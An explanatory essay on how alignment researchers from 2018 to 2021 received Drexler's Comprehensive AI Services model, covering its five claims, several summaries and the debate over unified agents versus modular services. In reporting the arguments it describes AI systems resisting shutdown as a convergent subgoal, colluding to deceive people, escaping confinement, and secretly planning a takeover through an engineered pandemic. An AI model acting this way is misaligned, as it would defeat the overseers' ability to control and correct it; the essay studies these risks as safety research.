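# How alignment researchers received the Comprehensive AI Services model, 2018 to 2021

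## What does the Comprehensive AI Services model claim?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence might come to match and then exceed human ability at every kind of task. In this model the general ability belongs to a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited job, and no single machine has to possess all of it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the model its full statement. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had made his name with books on nanotechnology, wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre of the University of Oxford, and the institute published it as its first technical report of 2019. (The abbreviation CAIS now also stands for the Center for AI Safety, an unrelated organisation.)

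*Reframing superintelligence* began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Rohin Shah, in his summary *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, called the combined text a "gargantuan 210 page document". It has a preface, an introduction, an overview and forty numbered sections. Most of the headings are assertions, so the table of contents outlines the argument. Drexler warned that the sections overlap and that he had made only a modest effort to make their terms consistent. Oxford's archive entry gives the publication date as 1 January 2019 and the review status as "Reviewed (other)", without specifying the kind of review. On 3 January, Drexler presented the model at a workshop in Puerto Rico on beneficial artificial general intelligence. His slides, *The Comprehensive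 AI Services framework* (2019), reduce it to a chain of short questions and answers.

### The picture Drexler opposed

When Drexler wrote, discussion of extreme AI risk usually began with a single machine. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Drexler's institute, examined the dangers at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long made similar arguments. In the version Drexler attacked, a system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at improving. Before long it surpasses everyone else and can reshape the world to suit whatever goal it happens to have. Drexler called such a system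 an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, meaning a single, generally capable system that pursues its own long-term goals and contains the means of its own improvement.

An agent of this kind is goal-directed, meaning it plans and acts over a long period to bring about some state of the world. Software that ran a company for decades to make its owner as rich as possible would be goal-directed, unlike software that labels photographs.

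Decision theory makes this idea precise. It assigns each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility. If an action *a* leads to outcome *o* with probability P(*o* | *a*), the expected utility of the action is the sum, over all outcomes, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem does not show that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be a maximiser with preferences about the whole future of the world, even if such a machine would avoid inconsistent choices.

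Such a machine could be dangerous even if its goal were harmless. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking to him around 1990 that a machine could pursue a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that some aims help with almost any long-term goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to share them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources as these convergent instrumental subgoals. An agent with such subgoals has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its final goal.

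Drexler accepts this reasoning for the agents it describes. He thinks that Bostrom qualified it carefully and that others applied it too broadly. The argument covers agents whose goals concern the future, and Drexler sees no reason why a highly intelligent system must have such goals. He draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, Drexler argues, a superintelligent system can also have a small, short-term goal.

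### From automated research to general ability

The Comprehensive AI Services model starts from what AI developers already do, which is produce AI services. These are systems that deliver bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. (Drexler sometimes uses "service" for the task and sometimes for the system that performs it.) The client may be a person who wants a page translated or another program that needs an image classified. A service can also use narrower services, as a self-driving car uses separate components for vision and planning.

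Building an AI service involves choosing a design, assembling training data, training the system, testing it, releasing it and studying the complaints. Drexler's central inference is that if advances in AI allow people to gradually automate all human tasks, they will also allow people to gradually automate AI research and development, because its tasks are human tasks too. He calls this R&D automation, and he could point to early cases from 2017, in which researchers had used machine learning to search for better neural network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the search space, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But even narrow automation lets researchers test their ideas faster, and some of those ideas will be tools for further automation.

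Progress then speeds up further progress, and here the model differs from the older picture. The technology improves as a whole, with one system proposing designs, another training them and a third measuring the results, while none of them rewrites itself. The released version of a service can be fixed software, which developers later replace with a new fixed version. Drexler supports this by distinguishing learning from competence. The two come together in people, but an AI system can perform a task without learning anything from it. In his example, a self-driving car that learned only from its own driving could not compete with a fleet that pooled its experience. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers it *N* times as fast as a single car would, the training cost per car falls to 1/*N*, and engineers can test new software before any car receives it.

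Drexler argues that the speed of AI development need not exclude people, because the fast loop concerns basic technology such as algorithms, training methods and components. People may slow the loop if they take part in it, he says, but they can set its objectives and monitor its output from outside. Applications that act on the world are also outside the loop, and he considers human guidance part of the work of developing them, since a product that ignores what its users want is a bad product.

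The collection of services is general because one of its services is developing new services. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities. If a collection can produce a new service whenever a client needs one, it has that ability even though no single service does. The Drexler slides summarize this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". In the report, he pictures the possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover parts of it. If a new task falls in a gap between tiles, a second layer of systems can train a service on demand to fill the gap, which requires data, computing and a delay the first time. A third layer consists of broader systems that need still more resources and carry out AI research on the problem.

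Drexler starts from the premise that AI will eventually be able to do every human task, which he labels a hypothesis. He was addressing readers who feared an intelligence explosion, and they had already accepted this premise. For them, the argument establishes that runaway progress does not require an AGI agent. It does not settle whether people would build such agents anyway, which the further claims below address.

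### The superintelligent translator

Drexler uses machine translation as his main example of how a system can be very competent at a bounded task. A translation system takes in one string of text and returns another. Each passage is a separate episode that ends when the translation is complete.

Superb translation would take enormous knowledge. To translate a chemistry textbook, a sports column or a philosophical treatise well, a system needs some grasp of the subject and of what people mean when they write. Systems of the time had taken a small step in that direction. Google had trained one on tens of millions of pairs of sentences and then, with little change to the design, trained a single model of 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to handle 12 language pairs. Researchers found that its internal encodings of sentences with the same meaning lay close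 together, whatever the language. Drexler asks the reader to imagine this continuing until the system knows more about every subject than any person does, while its task is still only to translate the sentences it is given.

Minsky's chess player shows that a narrow task is not quite enough for safety, since more computers might improve the translation of even one sentence. Drexler answers that developers score a translator on speed and cost as well as quality, and give it limited machinery. Under these conditions, time spent planning to acquire a data centre is wasted, and stronger optimisation removes such planning more thoroughly. The same argument applies to the task of developing a good translator from given data, within a set budget and deadline. No one has to define translation formally for either task, which mattered to readers who worried about how anyone could specify a goal to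 a superintelligence without fatal gaps.

Translation is a favourable example for the model because it has a natural end and requires no action in the world. Drexler says the range of tasks like this is an open question, and he thinks the same broad knowledge would bring enormous risks if an autonomous, profit-maximising corporation had it. For larger undertakings, he proposes dividing the work. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and goes on to steal resources and kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many different jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and allocating money, and that patients, physicians and regulators are in a position to object. He sees no development path on which anyone would give all of that to one system as a single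 task.

### Five claims

Drexler spread his conclusions over many sections. Together they amount to the following claims, many of which alignment researchers later disputed.

1. Comprehensive services will come before AGI agents. A system that could improve itself into a superintelligence would first have to be very good at developing AI. Its makers could apply that skill to ordinary development work before they sealed it inside a self-modifying agent, or instead of doing so. Drexler adds that AGI agents are widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs, while services grow out of existing practice.

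2. R&D automation will drive the acceleration of AI progress. It is, he argues, the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. An agent that improves itself has to contain everything an automated research process contains, and it must be tightly integrated and autonomous as well. Drawing a boundary around the process makes none of it simpler.

3. A system of rational agents need not behave as one rational agent. Drexler first deflates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. An agent that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, so they say little about how a system will behave in the world. Nor is there any standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can get stuck in an outcome that every one of them likes less than another they could have reached. A client who faces many agents can also do what nobody can do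 with one: ask a competitor, or pay a critic. Against the worry that superintelligent systems would secretly cooperate to deceive people, he answers that collusion is fragile where the systems are numerous and differ in their training and information, where they keep no memory from one problem to the next, and where a single defector can expose the rest.

4. Unified agents have little extra value. People want the car driven or the theorem proved, and a collection of services can do these things, including the job of coordinating the other services behind one smooth interface. Part of this claim is true by definition. Because "comprehensive" covers whatever "general" covers, Drexler says, anyone who thinks that an AGI agent could offer something more has either misunderstood the model or rejects it as unfeasible or incoherent. The empirical part concerns competition. He grants that speed will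 push people to give machines control of missile defence or financial trading. At the level of strategy he sees little such pressure, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also put excellent options before a person, who can choose among them quickly if need be.

5. Services can help to contain the agents that come later. Drexler expects that someone will build AGI unless others actively prevent it, and he admits that advanced services would make it easier. But the agent would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent capabilities of its own. In the interval, which he calls a period of unopposed preparation, defenders could run design contests between simulated attackers and defenders. The physical simulations could be biased in kind towards the attackers, while the proposed security services received an advantage in quantity as large as the designers liked. The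 defenders could then deploy, with ample resources, the security and surveillance systems that came out of the contests. Bostrom had defined a "superpower" as a capability that at most one agent can hold at a time, and in a prepared world a new agent would hold none.

The fifth claim is the least developed. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore, and the account sets aside how rival governments would come to agree on impartial security services. The fifth claim also depends on the first, because there is time to prepare only if services arrive early.

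### Forecast and recommendation

The slides label the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the report has a section on the distinction. The descriptive claims include forecasts that AI research will continue to automate itself, that services will expand to cover nearly everything, and that powerful agents, if they come, will come afterwards. Drexler also forecast that familiar harms such as misuse, accidents and economic disruption would arrive sooner than people expected, and perhaps in more severe forms.

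Drexler's recommendations are more modest than his forecasts. He wanted guidelines based on what careful developers already did: testing systems before release, building them from distinct parts, and giving them bounded tasks. He wanted researchers to train models on news, fiction, law and other records of human opinion to predict what people would approve or disapprove of, so that other systems could check their plans against those predictions. He urged AI safety researchers to study how advanced services could contribute to safety. He also thought the older work on rational agents was still useful because it could show where a combination of services might begin to act like one. He thought people would be readier to adopt these recommendations because they fit the existing direction of commercial development.

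In describing the Comprehensive AI Services model, Drexler writes at several important points that something "will (or readily could)" happen, for example that broad services will precede superintelligent agents. Saying that it will happen is a prediction that events can refute, while saying that it readily could means only that a safer path is open, which remains true even if nobody takes it. Readers who interpret the phrase differently could therefore disagree about whether the model had failed while agreeing on all the facts.

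Risks remain on either reading of the model, and Drexler devoted a section to them. Services can make people with bad intentions more powerful, and they can please customers while harming them. Interacting services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he saw no bright line between agents and other systems that developers could use to recognise when this had begun. He expected particular difficulty from people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

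## How did the first readers summarise the report, and what did they accept?

### Readers of the drafts

The report's first reviewers had known its argument for months or years before it came out. Drexler writes in the preface that the Google Docs behind it were "widely-read", and his acknowledgements name nearly fifty people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, even though he was arguing against their picture of a single superintelligent agent. He also thanks the people who heard him speak at Yudkowsky's institute, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2018 he also presented the ideas publicly, in a London talk at EA Global, a conference series of the effective altruism movement.

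The text itself circulated less openly. Wei Dai is a computer engineer who regularly contributes to LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion took place. In a comment under Shah's summary, he said that a draft had helped prompt three posts he published in 2018. He had not cited it because it was circulating "semi-privately" and Drexler apparently did not want people to know that it existed.

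Two of those posts deal with what Dai calls human safety problems, the ways people's values and judgement may fail when AI changes their circumstances. Drexler had told him that the two problems in one post were "critically important", so Dai was disappointed that the published text gave the subject only three short paragraphs. In the preface, Drexler separates what AI systems might choose to do, which he considers fairly tractable, from what people might choose to do with them. Dai thought this division left out the case he cared about, in which nobody intends harm but AI makes human weaknesses worse. Shah replied that the model made him more hopeful about such problems, because developers could add services that estimate how disruptive a technology will be or point out people's blind spots. Dai then asked how anyone would build those services.

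Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of extreme suffering in the future, published his *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* in May 2020. He wrote it in 2017 and warns that it may not match the latest version of Drexler's work. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Comprehensive AI Services*, lists it as a summary of the 2019 report, but it is better evidence about the drafts. By 2017 Drexler already had the argument about automated research, the example of a translator with broad knowledge, the case against collusion and the claim that people could keep control of strategic decisions.

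The first two researchers to respond, in January 2019, had been following the work closely. Shah said it had been informing his views "for a long time now". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had talked with Drexler several times over the preceding months.

These conversations also affected what went into the report. From the drafts and from talking to Drexler, Shah had the impression that the early chapters contain the core of the model, while the later ones mostly respond to particular arguments or draw out implications. He gave the discussion of AGI agents as an example. Many people, including Shah, had kept telling Drexler that a unified system would outperform a collection of services, and Shah believed Drexler wrote about defending the world against such systems to answer them. This is Shah's guess about Drexler's motives, but it explains a choice Shah made in his own summary.

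### Shah's summary

Shah posted the summary on 8 January 2019. He focused on the early chapters because he found them more important for understanding the model, and described the later ones as speculation about strategy and the details of AI development. He explained what a service is, how automated research leads to recursive improvement of the technology, and why a collection of services that can create new ones counts as generally intelligent. He then asked whether such a collection is as dangerous as an AGI agent, and his answer is the longest part of the post.

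He reasons that a service with a bounded task does not run a long-term planning process, so it will not acquire the usual convergent instrumental subgoals. He makes an exception for subgoals that help with the task before the service reaches its bound. This exception could be wide. If a service has an hour to finish its work and can get more computers within ten minutes, the time limit alone gives it no reason not to get them.

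Shah adds that optimisation pushes a service towards its narrow task. If an internal process searches for outlandish plans, such as breaking out of the computer that confines the service, it will typically find none, and training will replace that process with processing that helps with the task. He borrows Drexler's comparison with vehicles. Engineers optimise a race car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither can do the other's job.

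Besides the bound, Drexler's argument requires developers to penalise the system's use of resources and its effects outside the task. Shah's summary omits this condition, although Drexler's translation example depends heavily on it.

One commenter rejected Shah's version outright, arguing that any box is full of holes and easy to break out of. Another, ESRogs, asked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would ever decide to seize more computing power if its developers just kept training it at Go. He thought it could become vastly better than any person without doing so. Shah defended the argument by saying that a system would have to try escaping several times to become good at it. The early attempts would fail, and training would then make further attempts less likely. Donald Hobson answered that an algorithm that got stuck so easily would not be very intelligent. He cited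 AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that could play perfect chess the first time somebody told it the rules. Shah replied that nobody knew how to build anything remotely like AIXI.

Shah's defence works for a system that learns only by trial and error during training. It is much weaker for a system that can form a new plan while in use, a case he had raised himself. The summary illustrates Drexler's point about separating learning from competence with an example from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. Developers can run the learning algorithm during training and leave it out afterwards, so the finished system repeats what it learned and no longer changes. In the first of two passages marked as his own opinion, Shah wrote that he did not think this point addressed the usual worry, which concerns systems that go on learning or planning after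 training. A fixed system might do this too, if it had an external memory in which to carry out its plans.

In the report, Drexler grants that a developer can combine learning and action in a single system, but he maintains that nobody has to, and that learning can be more effective when developers keep the two apart. This establishes that a safer design is available, but not that developers will choose it.

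Drexler had written that a system of rational agents *need not* maximise a utility function. According to Shah's summary, it is not the case that such a system *will* look rational in that sense, which is a stronger claim. Agents that share one goal and coordinate perfectly could act as a single maximiser, and Drexler's wording allows for this. He would not need to argue against collusion if such coordination were impossible.

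Similarly, Shah's readers could easily take transparency for a built-in property of the model. In Shah's account, services communicate through clearly defined channels, so people can understand the system even when they cannot see inside its parts. They can work out what a service could know from the information it receives, and they can watch which other services it calls on. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. Using services for preparing and delivering food would be normal, but a monitor could raise a warning if the system began to use services for synthesising neurotoxins. Drexler presents this as something developers can do "if we choose", and he declines to say that any one such measure will be necessary or sufficient.

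The second opinion Shah marked as his own is his disagreement with Drexler about whether unified agents would eventually perform better. He placed it directly after the argument it disputes, which makes clear that it is not Drexler's view.

In the last part of the post, on safety in a world of services, Shah says that systems will still take high-impact actions and that a single wrong one could be catastrophic. He wants safety researchers to codify good development practices, and he suggests services that test other services before release. He introduces this advice by saying that the model "suggests that we will not have AGI agents", which Drexler does not suggest. Baumann accurately says in his bullet points that, on Drexler's view, AGI is avoidable but remains the default unless people actively prevent it.

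### The newsletter version

Shah also edited the Alignment Newsletter, in which he summarised new AI alignment research and gave his opinions. He put the report among the highlights of issue 40, copying the description of the model from his post. He told readers that he had left out all of the implications and critiques.

Shah cut the summary to three paragraphs for the newsletter. They cover the study of how AI develops, the definition of a service and the automation of research, and they end with the prediction that all this should happen before anyone has a powerful AGI agent. Shah left out the arguments about safety, both marked opinions in their original form, and the explanation of why services are *comprehensive*. Someone who read only the newsletter would learn that services come first, but not how a collection of limited systems could amount to general intelligence.

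Shah's opinion in the Alignment Newsletter is warmer than the post and, read alone, exaggerates how far he agreed with Drexler. He was glad that Drexler had finally published, he "broadly" bought the general view, and he referred readers to the post for "a few nitpicks". One of those nitpicks was that he expected a unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks, which contradicts one of Drexler's main claims.

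The same issue helps explain what Shah did agree with. It summarised two posts from a series he had been writing, in which he argued that a superintelligent system does not have to be goal-directed. One post reviewed the reasons people might build goal-directed AI anyway. Shah mostly accepted that such systems could exceed human performance, but he thought alternatives might too. The other post listed some alternatives, including systems that follow norms and "bounded and episodic AI services". Drexler's model was a worked-out example of a possibility Shah already took seriously.

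### Ngo, McCluskey and Baumann

Richard Ngo published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January 2019. He wrote his summary before reading Shah's and revised it after Drexler commented on early drafts, though he cautioned that he might still have misrepresented Drexler. The summary is a numbered list that gives each of Drexler's steps separately, and is the most compact account of the whole model.

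Ngo, however, claims less for automated research than Drexler does. He says that services could improve AI technology recursively, "but usually with humans in the loop", much as science gives people better tools for doing science. He does not mention an intelligence explosion. Shah had written that basic research could improve without a human in the loop and that an intelligence explosion was still possible. The report mostly supports Shah, because in Drexler's account people need to guide the development of applications closely but not basic research. Ngo's phrase therefore fits only the applications.

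Ngo and Shah also differ on whether an individual service is a rational agent. Shah thinks it can probably be modelled as one, provided its utility function is bounded. Ngo says that services are not rational agents, which makes a system built from them even less likely to act as one. Both views have some support in the report, where Drexler says that people can model individual service providers as agents, but that there is little to gain from modelling a translator that way. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, since neither view implies that a service has plans for the whole future.

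Ngo changed Drexler's argument about later AGI agents. Drexler's security services were meant chiefly to constrain agents that somebody had already built. Ngo says that services will make it much easier to *prevent* the development of such agents, through better coordination and surveillance, if governments and others can muster the political will. That condition is fair, since Drexler's scheme also requires political agreement.

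Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor Blog, published *Drexler on AI Risk* on 30 January 2019. He begins by noting that Drexler does not dispute that an intelligence explosion might happen fairly suddenly and fairly soon, that aligning an AI's values with human values is hard, or that recursive self-improvement of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined would be dangerous. This summary corrects the easy mistake of taking Drexler for a sceptic about AI risk. McCluskey reads the model as a way to lower the risk that the first AGI conquers the world and to postpone the need for a permanent solution until people have better tools.

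McCluskey explained automated research through Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, which Drexler had first described in terms of machines that copy themselves. Worries about "grey goo", a runaway mass of such machines, later led Drexler to recommend factories in which no single machine could copy itself, although the factories could still make parts for better factories. McCluskey wrote that the services model likewise removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement. Ngo had noticed the same parallel. McCluskey added that the origin of an idea is weak evidence of whether it is right.

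McCluskey expected that if cancer research were divided into smaller jobs, as Drexler proposed, human checking of each job would delay a cure by hours to months compared with an unsupervised agent. He thought most people would accept the delay, but he found the case "unsettling" because it came close to a real incentive for building agents.

McCluskey was also the only one of the four to take up the report's last numbered section, in which Drexler estimates how a computer performing 10^15 operations a second (one petaflop) compares with the human brain. For a given task, let *f*(brain) be the fraction of the brain's activity that the task occupies, and let *f*(machine) be the fraction of the computer's capacity that a program needs to do the same task at human speed. The ratio of the computer's capacity to the brain's is then

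R = *f*(brain) / *f*(machine).

A speech recognition system of the time needed about 10^9 operations a second, so *f*(machine) is 10^9 / 10^15, or one millionth. Drexler assumes the equivalent work takes about a thousandth of the brain, which gives R = 1,000. Image recognition and translation each give about 100, and across all his comparisons the ratio lies between 10 and 1,000. He makes clear that the brain fractions are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to reverse the conclusion.

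McCluskey saw that this estimate weakens Drexler's assumption that responsible organisations would develop comprehensive services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. If human-level AI needed very expensive hardware, large and cautious institutions would probably build it first. If existing supercomputers are already enough, many more groups could try, and a poorly funded startup might be tempted to risk building an agent. He found the assumption plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

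Baumann gives the most space to Drexler's complaint that people imagine AI as if it were a living thing. He reproduces a comparison in which an animal learns from its own experience, must continue to exist to succeed, and must act in the world, while an engineered system can learn from pooled data and need not continue to exist, modify itself or act in the world. Shah mentions this theme only in passing and Ngo leaves it out, although Drexler included it in his abstract. The following table compares how each reader treated the report's main claims.

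| Drexler's claim | Shah | Alignment Newsletter | Ngo | McCluskey | Baumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Services come before AGI agents | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed: asks whether responsible developers will be first | Implied, not stated |
| 2. R&D automation drives the acceleration | Kept | Kept | Weakened: people usually in the loop | Kept | Kept |
| 3. A system of rational agents need not act as one | Strengthened: it will not | Dropped | Kept | Kept, by quotation | Changed: only the case against collusion |
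| 4. Unified agents have little extra value | Kept, with marked dissent | Dropped | Kept | Left open | Kept, with doubts about strategic control |
| 5. Services can help contain later agents | Kept, much shortened | Dropped | Changed: services help prevent agents | Reduced to a remark | Reduced to a remark |

The summaries left out more of the containment claim than of any other. Shah mentions security services that could constrain an AGI agent, but none of the summaries describes the period of unopposed preparation or the contests between simulated attackers and defenders. This is partly because Drexler placed this material late in a long report, in the chapters that Shah had deliberately skipped. Dai did read that section and questioned it at length in the comments.

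### Praise and agreement

In his afterword, written before most of these responses appeared, Drexler says he wanted the central ideas to be obvious once pointed out and that, judging by the AI research community's reaction so far, he had "largely succeeded". The public responses from people working on AI safety were friendly, but few treated the model as obviously true.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, selected Shah's post as one of the site's curated articles. He called the report one of the most interesting things written on AI alignment in the past year, but disagreed "with large parts of it" and noted that he was not working at the research level himself. Another commenter later credited Drexler with moving the discussion forward by making concrete the intuitions many people had been relying on, but did not think those intuitions were very good at modelling AGI.

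Ngo made the same separation at the start of his post, where he considered the ideas important but was "skeptical about many of the conclusions". He was sympathetic to one of the central forecasts, that services able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs would arrive significantly before any single superhuman AGI. His own reason was that deep learning might keep succeeding wherever training data is plentiful without learning to reason in general ways. A system could then learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

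Drexler argued that anyone who could build a self-improving agent would already have the means to build services. Shah's reason was that structured approaches tend to become available sooner and need less computing. The three agreed about the order of events but relied on different assumptions. If deep learning produced general reasoning early, Ngo's reason would no longer hold, but Drexler's argument would be unaffected.

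In the comments, Shah clarified that he thought Drexler's scenario more likely than any one rival, because it extends existing trends while the others need something new, such as a complete map of a brain. He did not think it more likely than all the rivals together. When a reader asked whether Drexler meant that nobody would ever need to design a friendly superintelligent agent, Shah thought this fairly unlikely. He thought it much more likely that nobody would need to design one that was *goal-directed*. After exchanging emails with Drexler, he also accepted that even opaque and closely integrated systems might well specialise in bounded tasks and so never search broadly for long-term plans.

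McCluskey was about 50 per cent confident that comprehensive services, together with a normal degree of vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He thought the approach was worth trying because it resembles standard practice and adds few risks, and he wanted somebody to make the paper more rigorous.

Baumann thought the ideas had "some merit" and liked how Drexler questioned key assumptions. He also thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts often imply, and he was "fairly sceptical" that competition would leave strategic decisions in human hands. Baumann reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, shared Drexler's view that designers could keep AI systems from colluding to deceive people.

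Some readers on LessWrong supported the model for practical reasons that did not depend on the forecast. One, ryan_b, argued that research money and time spent on a bounded service are not spent directly on an unbounded agent. Another liked the prospect of delaying AGI but recalled Drexler saying that he was only describing what would happen anyway.

### Slow takeoff and automated research

Shah had summed up Drexler's model as predicting an intelligence explosion, driven by automated research, before anyone builds a single AGI agent. In another comment under his post, a reader thought this similar to what Christiano calls slow takeoff, in which systems short of AGI already change the world almost as much as AGI does later. Drexler and Christiano both reject the idea that the world stays much as it is until one machine suddenly transforms it. But Christiano's claim is about how gradually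 the effects build up, and it could hold even if the earlier systems were all agents. The word "slow" also fits Drexler's model poorly, because he expects that the pace could become explosive, even though he sees no need for a technological discontinuity.

Of Drexler's main claims, readers objected least to the one about R&D automation. McCluskey doubted only whether human oversight was compatible with rapid progress. Drexler reports in his afterword that researchers had kept automating their own work while he was writing, and that progress had exceeded his expectations, above all in automating training and the search for new network designs. He gives no measurements there, so this is his own impression of the evidence for his forecast.

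## Would unified agents outperform a system of services?

The most common objection to the report was to Drexler's claim that unified agents have little extra value. Shah, Ngo and several commenters expected a single integrated system to eventually outperform a collection of services with defined jobs. Much of the safety case depends on whether they are right, because Drexler's protections, such as monitoring which services a system calls on, require the parts to be separate. If competition favours systems without separate parts, developers who want these protections will have to accept weaker products.

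### Shah's case for end-to-end training

In a structured system, people divide a task into stages and design or train each stage separately. Speech recognition worked this way for decades. One component turned sound into the basic units of speech, another matched those units to words, and a third estimated which sequences of words were likely. End-to-end training uses one network for the whole task. Engineers supply recordings and transcripts, and the training procedure adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the final transcript, without anyone deciding what the intermediate steps should represent.

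Shah expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, based on the history of deep learning. End-to-end approaches had already overtaken structured systems in computer vision and language processing, he wrote, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics.

Two years later Shah restated the claim more carefully. He argued that for any task, an end-to-end system does better than a structured one above some level of data, computing and model size, at least on the kind of examples it was trained on. Below that level, the structured system usually does better. This level is higher for harder tasks. As resources grow, end-to-end systems take over one task after another, while developers assemble structured systems for tasks that were previously out of reach. Shah expected this pattern to last until human-level AI and a little beyond, and did not claim to know what would happen after that.

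On this account, there are always services at the edge of what AI can do, but no particular service stays there for long. The claim is hard to refute, because a structured system that performs best today may still be replaced later. The clearest evidence against it would be a task on which the structured system stayed ahead no matter how much data and computing power developers gave its rival.

### Drexler's reply by email

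Shah and Drexler exchanged emails after the summary appeared, and Shah published an edited selection with Drexler's permission. Drexler wrote that many people wrongly expect AGI agents to be more integrated, flexible or efficient than services. He blamed an "illusion of simplicity" that comes from hiding the mechanism in an opaque box.

Drexler concluded that whatever mechanism integrates an agent's abilities should also be available for connecting services. Services could exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers that a network can interpret but people cannot. Developers could jointly tune systems that often work together on a task. A kind of directory could match each new task to the services best suited to it. This conclusion extends his report's argument that drawing a boundary around automated research does not simplify any of it.

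Drexler also thought that safety researchers habitually treated flexible optimisation as the problem. He said that optimisation typically constrains strongly what a system does. A system optimised for a bounded task may compute very flexibly, plan far ahead and draw on wide knowledge, and he regarded all of that as simply useful.

Drexler's answer on end-to-end training was that a broad set of tasks has no single kind of input and output. Translating a poem and planning traffic, for example, differ in both. The trained systems of the time were narrow, so their components formed chains, which are easy to train as a whole. General ability would require a network of such chains that is wider than it is deep. He expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and he attributed this to the tasks themselves rather than to the limits of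 human brains. Reusing a component across tasks would also carry over some of the good behaviour that developers had already trained into it.

Shah agreed that the idea of an AGI agent obscures how such an agent would work, and that the optimisation in current machine learning tightly constrains behaviour. But he thought people also seemed to do something else, since they can enter an unfamiliar field and quickly perform well in it. He said he did not understand this ability and suspected that the classic worries about AGI agents were really about it.

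He kept his claim about competition but limited it to performance on a given task. He thought a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and so would be more robust and easier to adapt. He guessed that people break large tasks into parts because they lack the data, computing power and brain size to do otherwise. He also thought the links between fields were sparse for the same reason, though he did not know how to argue for that.

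Drexler is right that being unified doesn't in itself make an agent more capable. But the best division of the work may not be one that a person would choose or understand, and where it isn't, end-to-end training has an advantage. Drexler's means of integration also have a drawback. Shah pointed out that the more closely developers integrate services, the more opaque the whole system becomes, which makes it harder to work out what information a service lacks and to notice malicious behaviour. Services that exchange unreadable vectors and train together might match a unified system, but they would lose much of what made them attractive.

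### Modularity and long-term goals

When Wei Dai asked for a summary of the exchange, Shah separated two questions that the phrase "AGI agent" had conflated. The first was whether future systems will be transparent and modular or opaque and closely integrated. The second was whether, if they are opaque and integrated, they will pursue long-term goals in the dangerous way described in the classic arguments.

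Shah and Drexler disagreed about modularity. Shah was unsure whether they disagreed much about goals, but he remained worried about inner optimisers. Developers select a network because it does well in training, but that network may run its own search for ways to achieve an objective they never chose.

This worry had grown when he revisited his summary two years later. In 2019 he had defended the model by saying that a system would become good at escaping only through failed attempts. He now wrote that a system could make a plan to take over the world, find that the plan required engineering a pandemic, learn genetics from textbooks, and act only when it was confident of success.

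John Maxwell, another commenter, thought that generality and goal-directedness were probably independent. He suggested that a developer could replace the algorithm inside every service with a single universal learning algorithm without making the system any more of an agent. Shah mostly agreed, but added that if such an algorithm were discovered early, somebody would probably use it to build an AGI agent, because the agent could bring large economic benefits that services had not yet captured. This supports Drexler in one respect, since an agent would add less economic benefit if services could already do more.

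If modularity and safety are treated as separate questions, a very general system that performs bounded tasks on request would be evidence against Drexler's view of modularity but would leave much of his safety argument intact.

### Services that train together, and tools that become agents

A commenter called jvmncs doubted that developers would have to choose between modular and integrated systems. In the commenter's example, text classifiers, a keyboard autocorrect program and a translator all rely on one language service's representation of words and sentences. When one of them makes a mistake, the language service can use the error to improve the representation they share. The services keep their separate jobs while their developers train parts of the network end to end.

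This works directly when the services are differentiable, meaning developers can calculate how a small change to any parameter would change the final error. For other cases, jvmncs proposed treating the services as a stochastic computation graph, a network of calculations in which some steps involve chance. jvmncs then conjectured that any collection of services that can be described this way and trained end to end is equivalent to some agent that maximises utility.

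The conjecture came without a proof, and jvmncs acknowledged that a collection whose services create new services might not fit the description. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not show that such a collection makes plans for the future of the world, since an agent that does nothing also maximises some utility function. Shah broadly agreed with the example itself, but named opacity as the main drawback, since the shared representation would become steadily more specialised and harder for people to interpret.

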